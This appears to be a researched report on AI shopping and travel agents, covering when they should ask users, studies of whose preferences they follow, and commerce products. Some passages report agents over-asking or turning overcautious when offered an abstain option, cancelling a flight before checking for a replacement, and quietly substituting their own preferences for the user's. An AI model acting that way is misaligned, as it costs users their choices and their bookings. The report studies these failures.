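Ana might similarly tell an assistant that she is saving for a flat, then explain after a terrible month why she deserves the harbour room. An assistant with access to her personal data might give in too easily. She might also be right about the room, and we can't learn from a simulated user whether she would regret it.

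## Can a model tell when a user's preferences leave the choice open?

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to choose an option. A real assistant can also tell Ana that her known preferences don't settle the choice, but first it has to detect this.

Suppose Ana has told the assistant that she prefers a harbour view to a street view, and the old town to the area around the station. The assistant finds two hotels at the same price. One has a harbour view but is near the station, and the other is in the old town but overlooks a street. Nothing Ana has said shows which advantage matters more to her, so the choice is indeterminate. If one of the hotels had both advantages, her two statements would be enough to decide between them.

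Even a complete ranking can leave the choice open, because it doesn't show how much more one extra is worth than another. Suppose Ana ranks a harbour view first, then free cancellation, breakfast and late check-out. One room offers the view and late check-out, and another offers cancellation and breakfast. In the earlier example, the view was worth 80 euros to her and cancellation 30. If breakfast is worth 20 and late check-out 5, she should take the room with the view, by 85 euros to 50. But a guest with the same ranking who values the view at only 40 euros, and the other extras as Ana does, should take the other room, by 50 to 45.

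An indeterminate choice is different from indifference. If Ana likes both rooms equally, the agent can pick either. But when the choice is indeterminate, she may have a strong preference that the agent doesn't know about.

### Answering, asking and stating an assumption

The agent could simply book the hotel with the harbour view, in which case it has probably used its default preference to settle what Ana left open. It could recommend that hotel and add, "I assumed the view matters more to you than the location." Or it could ask Ana which of the two matters more.

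If the agent chooses without telling Ana, it takes the decision away from her without her knowing. If it states its assumption, she can overrule it, but only if she reads the assumption before the booking becomes final. If it asks her, she keeps the decision but is interrupted. She could end up in the same hotel in all three cases, so a match rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### A complete list that doesn't contain the answer

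*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tests whether models notice when a set of preferences doesn't settle a question. The researchers gave four models ranked lists of 50 to 200 items and asked 30 determined questions, which the preferences answer, and 30 undetermined ones, which they don't. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, none of which is among the newest now. An answer to an undetermined question counted as correct only if the model indicated that the preferences didn't settle it.

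Some questions asked which of two bundles of items a person would prefer. In the determined ones, one bundle was at least as good as the other item by item. In the undetermined ones, as with Ana's extras, neither was. These are the results for complete rankings of 50 items:

| Model | Determined: correct | Undetermined: said it couldn't decide | Undetermined: chose the bundle with the best single item |
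|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The models nearly always judged a bundle by its highest-ranked item. When one bundle contained a single highly ranked item and the other contained many lower-ranked ones, sometimes more than 20, all four models chose the single item every time. An agent that follows this rule would give up breakfast, free cancellation and any number of other extras for Ana's harbour view.

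The rule fits some people, who care about one thing above all, and a model that stated it as an assumption would give a useful answer. But the models rarely stated it. Even when the researchers also counted stated assumptions as correct, no model scored above 23%.

The unusual format of the lists doesn't explain the result either. In another version, the prompt described a person's favourite dishes in ordinary sentences and asked, for example, whether they would prefer sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya. GPT-5.2 never recognised an undetermined choice in 60 attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so once. Both answered all the determined questions correctly.

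The same two models did better when the question concerned an item that the person had never ranked. They acknowledged the gap between 33% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and the wording. Models apparently detect that an item is missing from a list more easily than they detect that a complete list doesn't contain the answer.

Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists. It didn't help with undetermined bundles, where every answer was wrong because the models wrote the same assumption into their programs. (The study also covers matching markets, where many people's preferences have to fit together and sometimes no solution of the requested kind exists.)

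### Offering "not enough information" as an answer

A developer might try to fix this by adding "there is not enough information to decide" to the possible answers. One of the study's tests shows why this can backfire. The prompt contained 150 statements about 100 items, each saying that the person preferred one item to another. Sometimes a chain of nine statements connected the two items in the question, which settled the answer. Sometimes no chain did. The table shows how often each model was right:

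| Model | Answer exists, option not offered | Answer exists, option offered | No answer exists, option not offered | No answer exists, option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

With the option to answer that the preferences didn't determine a choice, Gemini answered every question correctly. Claude answered that a choice was undetermined only when it had this option, and then it scored only 33% on the questions that did have an answer. A developer who tested only the undetermined questions would have missed this side effect.

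GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B scored well on the undetermined questions even without the option, but mainly because they stopped searching too early. They found every chain of three statements, but when a long chain connected two items, they often answered that the items couldn't be compared. A high score on undetermined questions therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise an open choice.

### Not every gap needs a question

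An agent that asked about every gap would soon annoy Ana. If a third hotel at the same price has a harbour view and is in the old town, the agent can book it without knowing which of the two she values more.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule. The agent works out which options would be acceptable under each set of preferences the user might have. If at least one option is acceptable under every set, the agent should choose such an option. If each set has acceptable options but no option is acceptable under all of them, it should ask the user. If no option meets the user's firm requirements, learning more about the user's taste won't help, and the agent should propose relaxing a requirement, such as the maximum price.

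The researchers tested this with 4,320 tasks, including choosing an apartment and scheduling a meeting. The tasks came in pairs. Both tasks in a pair had the same kind of uncertainty, but only one required the agent to intervene. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of tasks, and did so for both tasks in 85.6% of pairs. Half of the tasks called for action, and Astra failed to act in 303 of those, or about 14%. It made only 18 errors in the other half, a rate of less than 1%. Claude Sonnet 5's error rates were about 22% on tasks that called for action and 4% on the others.

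These models mostly intervened too often, whereas the models in the bundle test rarely answered that a choice was open. Newer models may explain the difference, or the prompt may, since it listed asking as a possible response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became too cautious in the earlier study when the researchers added such an option. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to separate the explanations.

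The prompt matters, though. On another 540 pairs, Li and colleagues added a precise description of what each response had to contain, and the share of pairs in which Astra got both decisions right rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. Astra also used the feedback it received well, reaching a correct final choice in 99% of 540 tasks that required asking a question or relaxing a requirement.

The rule is harder to apply to a real hotel search. In the benchmark's preference tasks, only one comparison was missing, so the user's ranking had only two possibilities. Ana could weigh price, view, noise and location in countless ways, and hardly any room would be acceptable under all of them. If the agent applied the rule strictly, it would have to ask nearly every time.

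### What agents do when nobody mentions asking

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The agents' instructions didn't mention that a request might be incomplete. The team first collected requests that three junior researchers had rewritten after seeing an agent's report. Of the 176 rewritten requests that added information, 45% added limits such as a time or place, 37% added precise terms, and 33% added preferences, such as how to compare the options.

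The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave both the complete and the incomplete versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They sorted the responses to incomplete requests into three groups:

- Ask: the agent asked the user for clarification.
- Assume: the agent stated an assumption and continued.
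- Unaware: the agent answered as if nothing were missing.

The most common result for all three agents was failing to notice a gap. When they did notice one, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking the user. Their reports were still well supported by sources, so a user might not realise that a report had answered a different question from the one they meant.

Reports that stated an assumption had usually lost more quality than reports by unaware agents, but stating the assumption didn't necessarily cause the greater loss. The agents may have noticed only the most serious gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and those would have harmed the reports anyway.

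Leaving out preferences generally reduced quality less than leaving out limits or terms, and the reduction was often not statistically significant. This does not show that an assistant can safely guess a user's taste, because the preferences in this study mostly concerned what a report should compare or how it should present the answer. They also appeared in fewer questions, so an effect was harder to detect.

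### Asking less when it is time to act

A model may judge that an agent should ask the user before acting, yet not ask when it does the task itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 156 short scenarios about purchases, messages, calendars and files. The benchmark separates two reasons to ask. An agent may lack a fact, such as which of two files the user means, or it may know every fact but still need permission, for example to delete a file permanently when the user asked only for a tidy folder.

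The models first judged a proposed action. They then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, one of which let them ask the user a question. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differ in several ways. In the second test, the model never saw the proposed action and nothing in the prompt mentioned permission. An agent that thinks of a milder action may not need to ask. But the results show that a developer can't estimate how often an agent will ask by having it judge examples.

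Even the judgments depended on wording. Five equivalent ways of presenting the decision changed how often a model chose to act by between 4.2 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 (GPT-OSS-20B). When a written rule determined the right decision, however, the three models tested followed it at least 97% of the time. So an instruction such as "ask before booking anything non-refundable" should work much better than relying on the agent to judge when to check.

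People also disagree about when an agent should ask. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. How often someone wants to be asked seems to be partly a matter of taste. The students rarely labelled a scenario as missing a fact, so Pochampally's results mostly concern permission and may not apply when the agent lacks information about what a user likes.

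The timing of a question also matters. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one safe to carry out and the other containing a reason to stop. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents raised the problem only after causing it. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel first, find no suitable seat, and report the problem only after the user has lost the original seat.

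### What users do after answering a question

Asking people about their preferences also changes how carefully they check the recommendation. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

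Each recommendation covered three smaller decisions, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. With a smart lock, for example, the requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it. Every participant saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement.

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, and only 17% of them agreed that answering took extra effort. They were also less likely to request a change because of a personal preference (11% of cases, compared with 19%). That benefit may be smaller in practice, because the version without questions filled in the preferences at random, and a real assistant might guess better.

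But people who answered questions also spent less time reviewing the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted more of the correct recommendations unchanged (76% versus 61%) and more of the faulty ones (52% versus 39%). The questions made people more likely to accept recommendations in general, without making them noticeably better or worse at telling good ones from bad ones.

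Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation unchanged when the error was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% did so when it was elsewhere. Answering may make people feel they have dealt with that part of the decision, or they may have liked those parts better, since the remaining part followed a randomly chosen preference. The study can't separate these explanations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts they have asked about.

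The faulty recommendations never contradicted the participants' answers. Someone who wanted to install the lock themselves still got that option, but the lock would arrive after the deadline. We therefore don't know what happens when an assistant asks Ana whether she wants a harbour view, she says yes, and it books a street room. She might notice this more easily because her answer is still fresh, or she might assume the assistant had followed it.

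### When is a question worth asking?

Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much a wrong guess would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong hotel would be worth 30 euros less to Ana. Answering a question costs her time and attention worth 1 euro and settles the matter. Reading a stated assumption costs her 20 cents, and she corrects half of the wrong ones in time. The expected costs in euros are:

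| The agent's response | 70% sure of her preference | 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0.30 × 30 = 9.00 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 |
| State the assumption | 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 30 = 4.70 | 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.50 |
| Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent should ask when it is 70% sure. When it is 98% sure, the burden of a question outweighs its benefit, and stating the assumption is slightly better than guessing silently. If one hotel is best under every preference Ana might have, the agent cannot pick the wrong one, so it has no reason to ask.

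The user study suggests that asking has a further cost, because answering a question may make Ana more likely to accept a faulty recommendation. Suppose one recommendation in ten contains some other error that would also cost her 30 euros. If answering raises her chance of accepting such a recommendation from 39% to 52%, the expected cost of asking rises by 0.1 × 0.13 × 30 = 0.39 euros, to 1.39 euros. Asking is still cheaper than guessing silently if the guess has more than about a 5% chance of being wrong.

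The threshold is much higher when mistakes are easy to undo. If Ana would notice the wrong hotel and could switch with 3 euros' worth of effort, asking a question costing 1.39 euros would be better than guessing silently only if the guess had more than a 46% chance of being wrong.

All of this depends on the agent estimating its own uncertainty realistically. The bundle test gives reason to doubt that it does, because a model that treats the highest-ranked item as decisive behaves as if it were certain, and so would always calculate that no question is worth asking.

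People often form a preference only while answering a question about it. If Ana does this, her answer is still a good reason to book one hotel over the other tonight. But an assistant that records it as a lasting preference might not ask again on her next trip, when she could well answer differently.

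## Can choices alone show whose preferences an agent follows?

Suppose an agent books Ana the harbour room without asking her anything, and she is pleased with it. This has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have acted on her taste. The model behind it may favour harbour views for everybody. The agent may have misread the list, perhaps missing that the street room was refundable. Or the choice may have been so close that another run would have ended differently. Economists call this an *identification problem*, meaning that several explanations fit the same data, so we can't tell from the data which one is true.

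### How much of the agent's value comes from the user?

In this invented example, an auditor works out from many choices that Ana's agent values a harbour view at HK$400. Ana herself values it at HK$771, the average for guests in the Hong Kong survey. The model's default is HK$264, which is what Reusens and colleagues found for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the prompt contained nothing about the user. If the agent's value is a weighted average of the other two, with a share w of the weight on Ana, then

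400 = w × 771 + (1 − w) × 264

w = (400 − 264) / (771 − 264) = 136 / 507 ≈ 27%

The agent's choices supply only one of the three values in this calculation. If the auditor doesn't know the other two, almost any share is possible:

| User's value (HK$) | Model's default (HK$) | Weight on the user |
|---|---|---|
| 771 | 264 | 27% |
| 771 | 100 | 45% |
| 771 | 390 | 3% |
| 500 | 264 | 58% |
| 400 | 264 | 100% |
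| 1,336 | 264 | 13% |

The last row uses the amount guests with a harbour view wanted for giving it up. So the agent appears half as loyal if researchers ask Ana what she would accept to lose the view instead of what she would pay to get it. Guests with a city view would pay only HK$291 for a harbour view, and no weighted average of 264 and 291 equals 400.

The default is also hard to determine. GPT-4o valued the view at HK$116 or HK$365, depending on which room came first. If Ana's agent used GPT-4o, the same HK$400 would imply a 43% weight on her preferences with the lower default, or 9% with the higher one.

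A single booking shows even less, because we can tell an agent that follows Ana from one that follows the default only if the price is between HK$264 and HK$771.

### The same rooms for a different user

An auditor can get further by keeping the rooms the same and changing the user. Suppose Ana's brother values the view at HK$171, and the agent's value drops from HK$400 to HK$239 when it books for him. If the default and the weights are the same for both users, subtracting one equation from the other removes the default:

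w = (400 − 239) / (771 − 171) = 161 / 600 ≈ 27%

The auditor still has to know what both users want. They can invent users with known preferences, as Abels and colleagues did with their personas. Without knowing the users' preferences, the auditor can see from the drop from 400 to 239 that the agent responds to the user, but not whether it responds enough.

The instructions may also cause a weak response, as they partly did in the lottery study by Ellis and Huang. If Ana wrote only "a view would be nice", HK$400 may be a reasonable interpretation, and the agent may be following her as well as it can. An auditor could test this by stating the HK$771 in the prompt.

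Real agents may not average the two values. The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues varied the user in this way. With the business persona, Gemini 3.1 Pro's value for the view rose from HK$264 to HK$17,106, while business guests in the survey valued it at HK$906. The formula would put about 2,600% of the weight on the user. A weight can't exceed 100%, so a weighted average doesn't describe this result, and the persona mostly changed how much the price affected the model's choices.

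Noise affects the size of the logit weights, which makes them hard to compare between models. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, therefore compares changes in the probability of choosing a hotel. Converting the weights to amounts of money also avoids the problem.

Reasoning errors can also look like preferences, which is why Abels and colleagues estimated the two together. A player who contributes little to a common fund may not care about the other player, or may simply fail to plan ahead. Beliefs can be mistaken for preferences too. An agent may pass over a refundable room because it thinks Ana is unlikely to cancel, not because it puts a low value on flexibility. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore ask the model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then look for the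 values that best explain both. This works only if the model's stated probabilities are the ones that affect its choices.

### An agent that misreads the menu

The theory in *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) centres on misreading. For example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the agent recommends one from a political science journal because its idea of the economics literature is broader than the user's. In the model, the agent receives a menu S, reads it as a possibly different menu I(S), and picks the option c(S) that it ranks highest in I(S). An outsider can see c(S) but not I(S) or the agent's ranking.

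The table lists their conditions. Here x ≻ y means the agent ranks x above y, x ∈ S means x is on menu S, and S ⊆ T means menu T contains everything on menu S.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The pick is on the menu. | c(S) ∈ S |
| Monotonic | Adding options to a menu never removes any from the agent's reading of it. | If S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T) |
| No shifted cycles | If the agent picks y from a menu and x from a longer menu that contains it, it ranks x above y. Such rankings never form a circle. | c(S) = y, c(T) = x and S ⊆ T give x ≻ y; never x ≻ … ≻ y ≻ x |
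| Doubly monotonic | The agent's reading of one menu contains its reading of another exactly when the first menu really contains the second. | S ⊆ T exactly when I(S) ⊆ I(T) |
| Idempotent | Applying the agent's reading a second time changes nothing. | I(I(S)) = I(S) |
| Consistent | If the agent picks x when y is available, it never picks y when x is available. | If c(S) = x, y ∈ S and x ∈ T, then c(T) ≠ y |
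| Aligned | The agent ranks the options as the user does. | x ≻ y exactly when the user prefers x to y |

The "no shifted cycles" condition works because the agent can only pick a room it has considered. If it picks the street room from a short list, monotonicity implies that it still considers that room when more rooms are added. If it then picks the harbour room from the longer list, it must rank the harbour room higher. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of picks fits their model exactly when such comparisons never form a cycle.

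But such an agent can make all the right picks for Ana and still not share her preferences. Suppose it mistakes every courtyard room for a street room. It recommends a harbour room whenever there is one and a street room otherwise. Ana ranks harbour first, street second and courtyard last, so the agent picks what she would from any menu that includes a harbour or street room. Since it never recognises a courtyard room, its picks can't show where it ranks them. It might even rank them above harbour rooms, and it would then start booking them for Ana if a developer corrected the misreading.

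Double monotonicity rules this out. The agent may mistake one room for another, but it never mistakes two different rooms for the same one. An outsider who sees the pick from every menu can then work out both the ranking and the misreading. The agent may still pick options that aren't available. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples, an agent with a clear ranking of three options recommends an option that isn't on the menu for four of the seven possible menus. Adding idempotence solves this, because the agent then has to read every menu correctly.

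Kops and Tsakas treat the consistency condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, as equivalent to this last case. But an agent that recommended the same harbour suite from every menu, including menus without it, would also satisfy the formula. An auditor should therefore check both that the formula holds and that each recommended option is on the menu.

Researchers can test whether a model's choices are consistent without knowing what the user wants. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes giving a model artificial choice problems and penalising inconsistent answers, without human feedback. Consistency matters in practice because others can exploit an inconsistent model with a *money pump*, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it poorer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied twenty models and found that circular preferences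 were less common in more capable ones. But an agent that always buys the cheapest room is also consistent, even if its user wants a different one, so more capable models may just be following their own rankings more reliably.

Testing for alignment takes a lot of data, because the theory assumes that the outsider sees a pick from every possible menu. Eight products make 255 menus, which an auditor could test in an afternoon. Twenty hotels make more than a million, and Ana will see only a few of them. The theory also assumes that the agent always makes the same pick from the same menu, so an auditor could mistake order effects and random variation for misreading or circular preferences. Kops and Tsakas leave random choice to future work.

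### An agent that follows the user some of the time

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, does allow for randomness. The paper separates *alignment*, how similar the agent's own preferences are to the user's, from *compliance*, how often the agent follows the user's preferences instead of its own. If α is the rate of compliance, then

P(agent picks x) = α × P(user would pick x) + (1 − α) × P(agent would pick x for itself)

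Choices based only on the user's preferences, or only on the agent's, follow the logit formula, so the odds of choosing one room over another don't depend on which other rooms are available. A mixture of two different preferences usually breaks this rule, and the size of the violation helps identify α.

This is Suleymanov's worked example, with rooms in place of letters. The last two columns show the choices after the street room has sold out:

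| Chooser | Harbour | Courtyard | Street | Harbour, no street room | Courtyard, no street room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Her agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

With all three rooms available, the agent seems to choose at random. When the street room sells out, Ana's odds between harbour and courtyard stay at 3 to 2, but the agent's change from even to 7 to 8. Write H and C for the chances of choosing harbour and courtyard from the full menu, and H′ and C′ for the chances after the street room has gone. Then

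α = (H_agent × C′_agent − C_agent × H′_agent) / (H_agent × C′_Ana + H_Ana × C′_agent − C_agent × H′_Ana − C_Ana × H′_agent)

The top line comes to 1/45 and the bottom line to 2/45, so α is one half. Subtracting Ana's half from the agent's choices leaves the preferences it follows the rest of the time, which rank the street room first, the courtyard second and the harbour last, the reverse of hers. When the street room sells out, the picks it would have received under those preferences go mostly to the courtyard, which is why the odds shift.

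If the agent's choices are identical to Ana's, the method can't distinguish an agent that obeys her from one that happens to share her taste. The difference would matter as soon as her taste changed.

A bigger limitation is that the model assumes an agent follows Ana on some occasions and itself on others. The agent that valued the view at HK$400 instead blends their values, giving Ana's taste a weight of 27% in every choice. A logit chooser with blended values never breaks the rule about odds, so the formula's numerator would be zero and α would be 0%. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores Ana.

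Odds can also shift for reasons unrelated to compliance. When a shop removes one product, the others may move up the page, and agents respond to position. People don't always keep their odds constant either, as the shoppers who switched televisions when a large one appeared would show. Every comparison in which the agent's odds shift should give the same α. If the values differ, the model doesn't fit.

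The test also needs a lot of data. The shift in the example is small, and by a standard calculation an auditor would need more than 2,000 picks from each menu to be reasonably sure that it wasn't chance. An auditor can run an agent that many times, but the formula also requires Ana's own probabilities, and she can't choose among the same three rooms thousands of times. Her impression of the agent is a poor substitute for data on its choices. In the experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which predates current models, people predicted what a chatbot would choose for a human user. Their predictions were much closer to the average person's choices than to the chatbot's.

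Suleymanov also considers an observer who sees only the agent's choices. With at least four options, the observer can usually identify two sets of preferences and how often the agent follows each, but not which set belongs to the user. In one example, the same choices could come from an agent that follows the user 75% of the time or one that does so 25% of the time. Repeating the test with a different user might settle it, because the agent's own preferences should stay the same while the other set changes. The owner of a shopping site can't easily do this, because the site's records mix the choices of many agents and many users.

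### What can a company learn from its customers' agents?

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) looks at the problem from the company's side. One customer wants a quiet hotel and another wants to be near a meeting. At current prices, the same hotel suits both, so their agents both book it. When the hotel must choose between soundproofing and better transport links, it can't tell from the identical bookings which improvement each customer would prefer.

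Suppose agents book the hotel 80% of the time, both for customers with meetings and for customers who want quiet. On some scale of value, transport links are worth 0.5 more than soundproofing to customers with meetings and 0.3 less to those who want quiet. The booking rate would be 80% whether all the customers had meetings or all wanted quiet, so even a million more bookings wouldn't show which feature they valued more.

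The records would be useful if the two groups behaved differently. If agents for quiet-seekers booked the hotel 80% of the time and agents for customers with meetings 20%, an overall rate of 50% would mean that the groups were equally large. Transport would then be better by 0.1 on average. In general, records can settle such a question, whatever the mix of customers, if the company can give each recorded action a score so that each group's average score equals what the change is worth to that group. In symbols, with d for that worth and v for the score,

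d(group) = sum over actions of v(action) × P(action, given the group)

Gupta tested this with GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, two small models that are no longer current. The models chose between travel offers, cloud services and office software for four types of invented customer. Mini picked the best option for the customer 73% of the time and Nano 56%. For each of 36 combinations of model, product, customer mix and type of record, Gupta calculated a range for the difference in value between two investments. All 36 ranges included zero, so none showed which investment was better. Records from a program that always picked the best option for the customer didn't show this in any case either.

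Part of the problem was that Gupta used a cautious method on limited data. In a separate simulation, the customer's type only slightly affected the agent's actions. Unlimited data would have settled the question, but 5,120 recorded actions did not settle it in any of 200 runs, even though the company also had 2,560 test actions for each type of customer.

Recording what the customer wanted worked better than recording actions. The models' reports of the customer's top priority settled three of nine comparisons, while the same number of recorded actions settled none. A simple program that copied the priorities from the input settled seven. It made no errors, so the company didn't have to use data to estimate an error rate.

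A real company would find this harder because it would have to know which types of customer exist, how agents behave for each type, and how much each type values each investment. Gupta supplied all of this by inventing the customers. An independent auditor could measure how the agents behave by running them for invented customers, but only real customers can show how much they value a quieter room.

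## What follows for assistants that shop and plan travel?

Unlike an auditor, Ana can't run her assistant thousands of times before each booking. How much a bad choice harms her depends partly on whether the assistant can pay without asking her. Most of the main assistants in late 2026 can't, but OpenAI and Google plan to let theirs do so.

### What the assistants can do

In September 2025, OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT in the United States. ChatGPT suggested products, and users could buy one by tapping "Buy" and confirming the order, delivery and payment without leaving the chat. The feature ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, technical rules OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. ChatGPT sent the shop the order and a payment token, a code that worked only for that shop and that amount. The shop then accepted or declined the order.

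Shops paid OpenAI a small fee for each sale through Instant Checkout. According to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*, OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, the ranking considered whether a shop offered Instant Checkout, which OpenAI said was to give users a better experience. A shop that paid the fee could therefore rank above an equally good one that didn't.

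Instant Checkout lasted about six months. In March 2026, the president of Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, said that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools (Retail Systems, *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). TechRound reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there. OpenAI moved purchases to retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT and kept the protocol to support them. Forrester, an analyst firm, found that most merchants with such apps seem to send customers to their own websites to pay.

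OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how agents can pay without access to the user's card details. The wallet works through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and is available at first only to subscribers to the expensive Pro plan in the United States. The dot finds a product and goes to the checkout. The user then sees the shop, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan.

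Amazon and Google have similar products. This is where the main ones stood in mid-November 2026:

| Assistant | What it does | What the user does before payment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with retailers' apps | Recommends products and hotels | Usually pays on the retailer's site |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Finds a product and pays for it | Approves each purchase |
| Alexa for Shopping (Amazon, formerly Rufus) | Recommends and reorders products | Approves the order |
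| Alexa's Auto Buy | Orders a chosen product when its price falls far enough | Sets the price in advance |
| Universal Cart (Google) | Collects products from several shops | Pays with Google Pay or at the shop |
| Gemini Spark (Google, planned) | Finds a product and buys it | Sets criteria in advance |

Amazon's Auto Buy already pays without a final check. Engadget's *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* gives the example "Buy these headphones when they are $75 or less." The user has already picked the headphones, so Auto Buy doesn't make a subjective choice. Gemini Spark might have to make one. According to Infobae's *Google lanzó un carrito de compras con IA* (2026), users will give it criteria such as a brand, a model and a maximum price, and it will buy without human involvement. A brand and a model leave little to decide, but if the request were "running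 shoes under $100", the agent would have to choose the shoes.

Travel booking seems less advanced. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* reports that ChatGPT can send users to the Expedia and Booking.com apps. Google plans to add hotel reservations to its shopping protocol in the coming months. Ana, who pays in euros, may have to wait longer, because Google lists Canada, Australia and the UK as the next countries, but not the EU (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*).

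### Checks that don't depend on the user

Reusens and colleagues end the hotel study by advising developers to use larger models, randomize the order of options, and check that a higher price never makes a room more attractive. When an agent's choices make no sense, they suggest that the assistant fall back on simple rules that a person can read. They also prefer an assistant that a person supervises to one that acts alone. They based this advice on their results but didn't build an assistant to test it.

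Telling a model to ignore position barely works, so the developer has to change the list. Suppose an agent values Ana's harbour room 20 euros above the street room after taking the prices into account, but treats first place on the list as worth 30 euros. It books whichever room comes first. Shuffling the list once gives Ana the harbour room half the time, which is fairer to the hotels but doesn't help her much. If the developer runs the choice in both orders, the agent gives two different answers, which shows that position determined the choice, and the agent can then ask Ana which room she wants.

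The hotel study shows that running every pair of rooms in both orders can detect an order effect. It doesn't show whether users get better rooms when the assistant asks them each time the two orders lead to different choices.

Larger models should need this check less often than the small ones the researchers dropped. Gemini 3.1 Pro still favoured the first room, but its fitted weights imply a bias equivalent to only about HK$100 to HK$150 (US$13 to US$20). Its values also changed least when the researchers reworded the prompt or added randomness to the answers, while Llama 3.3 70B's changed most.

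But Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave the study's most extreme results when it booked for the student and the business traveller. Larger models may choose more consistently, but they still have to find out what the user wants. (The models also came from different companies and differed in more than size, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.)

The price check is meant to catch failures like the one in the hotel study, where one prompt led Gemini to prefer more expensive rooms. A developer could run it by offering an agent two identical rooms at different prices. Buecheler and colleagues ran a similar test with headphones and found large differences between models, so the test can help a developer choose a model. Using it to stop bad bookings in a live assistant is still only a proposal.

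Passing the price check doesn't prove much, however. An agent that always books the cheapest room passes, and so does one that counts price only slightly against a room. A stricter check would find the price at which the agent gives up a feature. Suppose a developer raises the price of the harbour room in steps, and the agent still books it at 500 euros more than the street room. For most guests, that difference would be a good reason for the agent to ask before booking, even though it never preferred a higher price.

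A spending limit caps the loss if the other checks fail. A limit in the request works only if the model follows it, as most of the capable models did with a $200 limit in the flight tests by Priyanshu and colleagues. A payment system can enforce a limit whatever the model does. Instant Checkout's tokens, for example, worked only for a specific amount.

OpenAI plans to let Wallet users set limits on spending, product categories and time periods, so that their agents can make routine purchases without asking each time. The first release did not include these controls, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*.

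Users also have to know which costs a limit covers. Engadget advises people who use Auto Buy to account for sales tax and delivery when they set a target price. A limit also gives the agent no guidance on choosing among the options under it. Ana's rooms cost 180 and 160 euros, so a limit of 200 euros would prevent an absurdly expensive booking, but the agent could still book the wrong one of these two rooms.

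None of these checks deals with flattering descriptions. In the hotel study, the longer description raised the value of the harbour view, though it added only mentions of sunsets over the water and famous people's boats. Hotels write their own descriptions, and Reusens and colleagues call for more work on protecting agents from them. A developer could reduce every listing to the same short set of facts before the model reads it. This would remove the flattering details, but also any real advantage that doesn't fit the format.

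### What the user sees before approving

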